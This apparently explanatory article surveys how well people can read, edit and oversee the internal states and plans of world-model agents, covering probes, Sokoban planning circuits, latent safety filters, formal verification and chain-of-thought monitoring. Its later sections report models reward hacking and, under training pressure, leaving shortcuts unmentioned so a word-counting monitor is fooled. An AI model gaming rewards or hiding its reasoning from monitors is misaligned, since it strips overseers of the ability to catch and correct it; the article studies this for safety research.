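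Better evidence comes from separate networks trained on a simulated wave. A probe for the energy reached an $R^2$ of only 0.13 on the network trained to predict the next state, but 0.99 on the network trained on the energy. The main result also holds in Poseidon-B, a fluid simulator with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained. Probes recovered the fluid's kinetic energy with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but editing it had almost no effect on the forecast.

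A single edit could have missed extra copies of the energy. Liao and Cao found such copies in networks that use the energy, so their estimates of how much those networks use it are too low. But the next-state predictor still did not use the energy when they edited up to 16 dimensions together, so hidden copies are unlikely to explain the main result.

In another experiment, twelve models were trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. Probes recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but the six models that relied on the shortcut had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.14, while the other six reached 1.00. This is good evidence that a model can have a perfect probe score and still perform very poorly out of distribution. A score based on editing the quantity correlated at 0.97 with out-of-distribution accuracy. That correlation mostly reflects the difference between two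 clearly separate groups in a task built to produce them, so it does not establish how well the score would rank ordinary models.

Neither study let the model choose actions, so neither could measure whether an edit changes what an agent does. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, measured this in a full agent. Sobotka searched for a small set of the network's parameters that is enough to store memories and act on them. As little as 0.16% of the parameters preserved the agent's full performance on its task. Sobotka then used these circuits to modify the agent's behaviour after training, and the edits worked 90% of the time on average.

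This is stronger evidence of control than any probe score, but it is less informative about meaning, because a person can know which 16,000 parameters to change without being able to say what the agent remembers. The circuit may also differ from the one the original agent relied on. Applying the same selection to undertrained agents improved them, so choosing which parameters to keep is partly a form of training. DreamerV3 acts through a trained policy, so a planner that searches through rollouts, such as LeWorldModel's, might respond differently to the same kind of edit.

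## Whether a readable state makes an agent's reasoning open to inspection

A person who can read the puck's position and velocity from a latent state still can't say why the agent chose a hard push over a gentle one. To check a decision, an inspector needs four things:

1. the options that the agent considered
2. the outcome that it predicted for each option
3. the objective that ranked those outcomes
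4. evidence that this ranking caused the action

Suppose the puck is at rest at position 0, the goal is to rest at position 1, and the planner compares two plans.

| Pushes | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | position 1, velocity 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | position 0.5, velocity 0 | 0.25 |

The agent starts with a push of 1 because the planning program executes the plan with the lowest cost. Anyone can confirm this by deleting that plan and rerunning the program, after which the agent starts with a push of 0.5. This record meets all four requirements as long as the inspector can decode the predicted states.

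### What a planner records and a policy does not

MPC can produce such a record every time it plans, though a much longer one. LeWorldModel scores up to 9,000 action sequences for a single Push-T plan. It then executes an average of the best sequences, which may not be one of those 9,000. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Later rounds tend to settle on one side, but an inspector should still ask for the forecast and score of the executed plan.

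The planner's cost is a single number, and an inspector needs readable state variables to explain it. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from a goal state at position 1 with velocity 0. A plan that ends at position 2 with velocity 1 then costs 2, half from the error in position and half from the error in velocity. If the encoder rotates the state by 45 degrees, the plan still costs 2 and the planner makes the same choice. But the whole cost now comes from the second coordinate, $(p+v)/\sqrt2$, which mixes position $p$ and velocity $v$, so the inspector can no longer separate their effects.

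A learned value function leaves less of the reasoning open to inspection. TD-MPC2's score for a plan includes an estimate of all the reward beyond its three-step rollout, and a log would contain that estimate but not the events expected to produce that reward.

DreamerV3's policy leaves even less to inspect, because it outputs an action without listing alternatives. Someone could feed that action into the world model afterwards and decode the forecast, but the policy never used this forecast, so even an accurate one would not be the reason for the action.

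### Plans inside agents without a separate world model

A policy may still compare options internally. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without an explicit world model.

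The agent's network has three layers of memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and the network updates its memory three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For either fact, the answer could also be "never".

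A probe with only 160 weights did far better on the agent's memory than on the raw board. Its outputs, joined across the board, form routes that usually connect boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. If $g$ is the memory at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for answer $k$, the edit is

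$$g' = g + w_k$$

Each edit marked squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction to take. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The experiment used 200 levels of each type and compared these edits with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
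|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, so simply disturbing the memory can drive the agent off the short route. But the probe's edits worked much more often, so the decoded plan almost certainly influences the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the agent replaces a decoded route that turns out to be blocked.

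In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and many of these channels are readable without a probe. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

The network builds a route in these steps:

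1. It marks short segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small filters extend the segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for the agent's own route changed its next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this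 gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The agent's objective was harder to find. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the route channels contain no measure of a route's length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because their segments join up sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Someone who looked only for a stored penalty on length might have concluded that length didn't affect the agent's choices.

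These results are strong evidence that people can read and alter an agent's plan, but they also weaken the case for a separate latent world model, because the agents learned to plan without one, though Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a transition model in the network's weights. Sokoban also made the plans easier to decode, since the network's memory has the same layout as the board and each move is in one of four known directions. LeWorldModel's 192 numbers have neither advantage. Even in Sokoban, 21 of the network's 96 channels remain unexplained.

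### Safety rules as costs on predicted states

If a planner has an explicit objective, people can add rules to it, like the hard-coded constraints in LeCun's 2022 design. LeCun (2023) calls this approach objective-driven AI and describes the cost as "discomfort". A safety rule can be one more term in that cost:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(\hat z_t)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if a predicted state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the puck has a speed limit of 0.6 and $\kappa = 10$. The plan (1, −1) reaches speed 1, so its cost rises from 0 to 10, and the planner chooses (0.5, −0.5) instead. The rule applies to every new goal without retraining, and the record shows which plans the rule excluded.

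Someone still has to write $c$. The blog post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the 2022 design could lead to "controllable and steerable" AI only if someone solves a hard problem in its built-in cost module. A rule against upsetting people is harder to write as a formula than a speed limit. The formula also takes latent numbers as input, so what it measures may change if the encoder keeps learning.

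Even a well-written rule fails if the latent state lacks the variable the rule refers to. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The rule was to keep the wax at or below 72°C. A safety filter used the world model to check each action and was meant to lift the pan before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials with colour and thermal images, but failed in 85% of trials with colour images alone.

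A probe on the colour images classified 87% of them correctly, but that figure could have given false reassurance because most of the images were safe. With safe and unsafe images weighted equally, the probe's accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A rule can also fail when the present state is readable. In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, and the rule was not to spill rice. A probe on colour images could detect a spill with 99% accuracy once it had happened, but the images didn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced this to one sequence.

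Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that no filter on the latent state can recover what the encoder dropped. If the encoder $\Phi$ gives two true states $x$ and $x'$ the same latent state, any such filter $r$ satisfies

$$r(\Phi(x), a) = r(\Phi(x'), a)$$

for every action $a$. For example, suppose a table ends at position 1.5 and the encoder receives one photograph of a puck at position 1. If the puck is at rest, doing nothing is safe, but if it is moving at speed 1, it will fall off. The filter has to make the same decision in both cases.

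Even when the state lacks a variable, the filter can provide some protection, because it could always reject the option of doing nothing and make the agent brake. Mootz and colleagues use held-out unsafe actions to set the filter's threshold so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action is at most, for example, 5%. This requires at least 19 held-out unsafe actions and works even with a poor classifier, though a poor classifier typically rejects more safe actions. The guarantee also requires that a backup action is always safe and that new unsafe actions resemble the held-out ones. A planner that exploits the model's errors may choose unsafe actions that don't resemble them.

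To measure how many safe actions a safety filter must refuse, researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. If 150 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to stop every unsafe action in the data. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels did best on this measure, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions of three designs. Such an encoder can recover information that the world model dropped, provided the camera recorded it.

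Better training can help when the camera records faint clues, such as wax that has started to melt. Kim and colleagues used thermal images during training and only colour images afterwards. This made the robot safer but also more cautious.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets people change which states are forbidden while the robot is running, by defining those states through their similarity in the latent space. This depends on latent distance, but in the tests of LeWorldModel described earlier, tipped cups were mixed in with upright ones in the latent space.

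### Verifying the model

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a stricter check, in which a person writes a rule in formal logic, for example that a warehouse robot must eventually deliver its package and always avoid collisions. While the robot learns a simplified model of the warehouse, a verifier calculates whether its policy satisfies the rule in that model and sends back corrections. In an unfamiliar place, a language model would write a new world model as a program and revise it whenever the verifier found a counterexample.

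The verifier proves facts about the model, so its guarantee for the warehouse depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of a collision over 50 steps in the model, and the model's probability for any event in a single step is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The true chance of a collision is then at most $1\% + 50\epsilon$. This bound is 6% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, but 51% if $\epsilon$ is 0.01, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

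Delgrange gives the example of a shortcut that the robot has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark such a route as uncertified, but this requires a good estimate of $\epsilon$ for places with little data. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so we don't know whether this would work for a robot with a camera.

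### Written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing can describe its options, expected outcomes and reasons in plain words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of this text should affect the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next word. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write something down and read it back, so on hard enough problems the text works as the model's memory.

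A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and an automated monitor can catch that. But on easier problems a model can do all the reasoning in its layers, so the text may not contain the real reason for its action. Even on hard problems, a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

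Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

If those signs are a fair measure of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the text remained of some use.

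Researchers disagree about whether to train models to be easier to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a model's chain of thought is legible and covers its reasoning, but advises against training on these scores because models could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a different training objective improved monitoring, even in models where it had deteriorated. It is not yet known whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

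*Monitorability Is Trainable* also lists three ways monitoring can fail, and each has a counterpart in latent world models. The text may omit relevant information, as the colour-only model omitted the wax's temperature. People may not be able to understand the text, just as they can't read a rotated latent state without a probe. Or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text, just as someone could be misled by the drag read from the PokeWorld model's state, which did not match the model's forecasts.

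### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Normally, a language model converts its internal vector into a word, and that word becomes part of its next input. Some newer designs feed the vector back directly, which preserves detail that a single word would lose and lets the model carry out long calculations without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a model might not need to write down any of its thoughts. The readable record would then disappear even if nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning.

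These vectors are latent states, but under Keon Woo Kim's definition they model the environment only if they track an external world. When a language model multiplies 17 by 24, one of its vectors might hold the partial result 340, but no later observation will test that number. If a latent world model predicts that the puck will be at position 1, the next photograph can show that the prediction was wrong. Training a model only to give correct final answers doesn't check its intermediate steps in this way.

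A model that reasons in continuous vectors could still learn to simulate its surroundings, and people might be able to decode that simulation. Both happened to some extent with the Sokoban agents, whose repeated memory updates are a form of continuous reasoning. But a general language model has no board whose layout its memory could match, and its plans may involve far more than moves in four directions.

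An inspector can trace an action to its cause more easily with latent planning than with written reasoning, but written reasoning is easier to understand. Suppose a robot burns the wax. MPC always takes its action from the plan with the best score, so the inspector knows which plan caused the action. If the log contains a penalty of zero for that plan, the fault lies in the forecast or in the rule applied to it. But the predicted states aren't in words, so the inspector needs a probe or a decoder to find the exact mistake. A language model might have written "the pan is cool enough", which anyone can understand, but the inspector would need to change that sentence and rerun the model to find out whether it affected the action.

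Designers can combine the two, as the PAN team did when it had a vision-language model choose among actions by their simulated results. An inspector can see the options and their predicted results, but a neural network ranks them, so the reason for the choice is again uncertain. A fixed formula could rank the results instead and make the reason certain, but designers would have to write it using variables that the latent state contains and the model predicts well.
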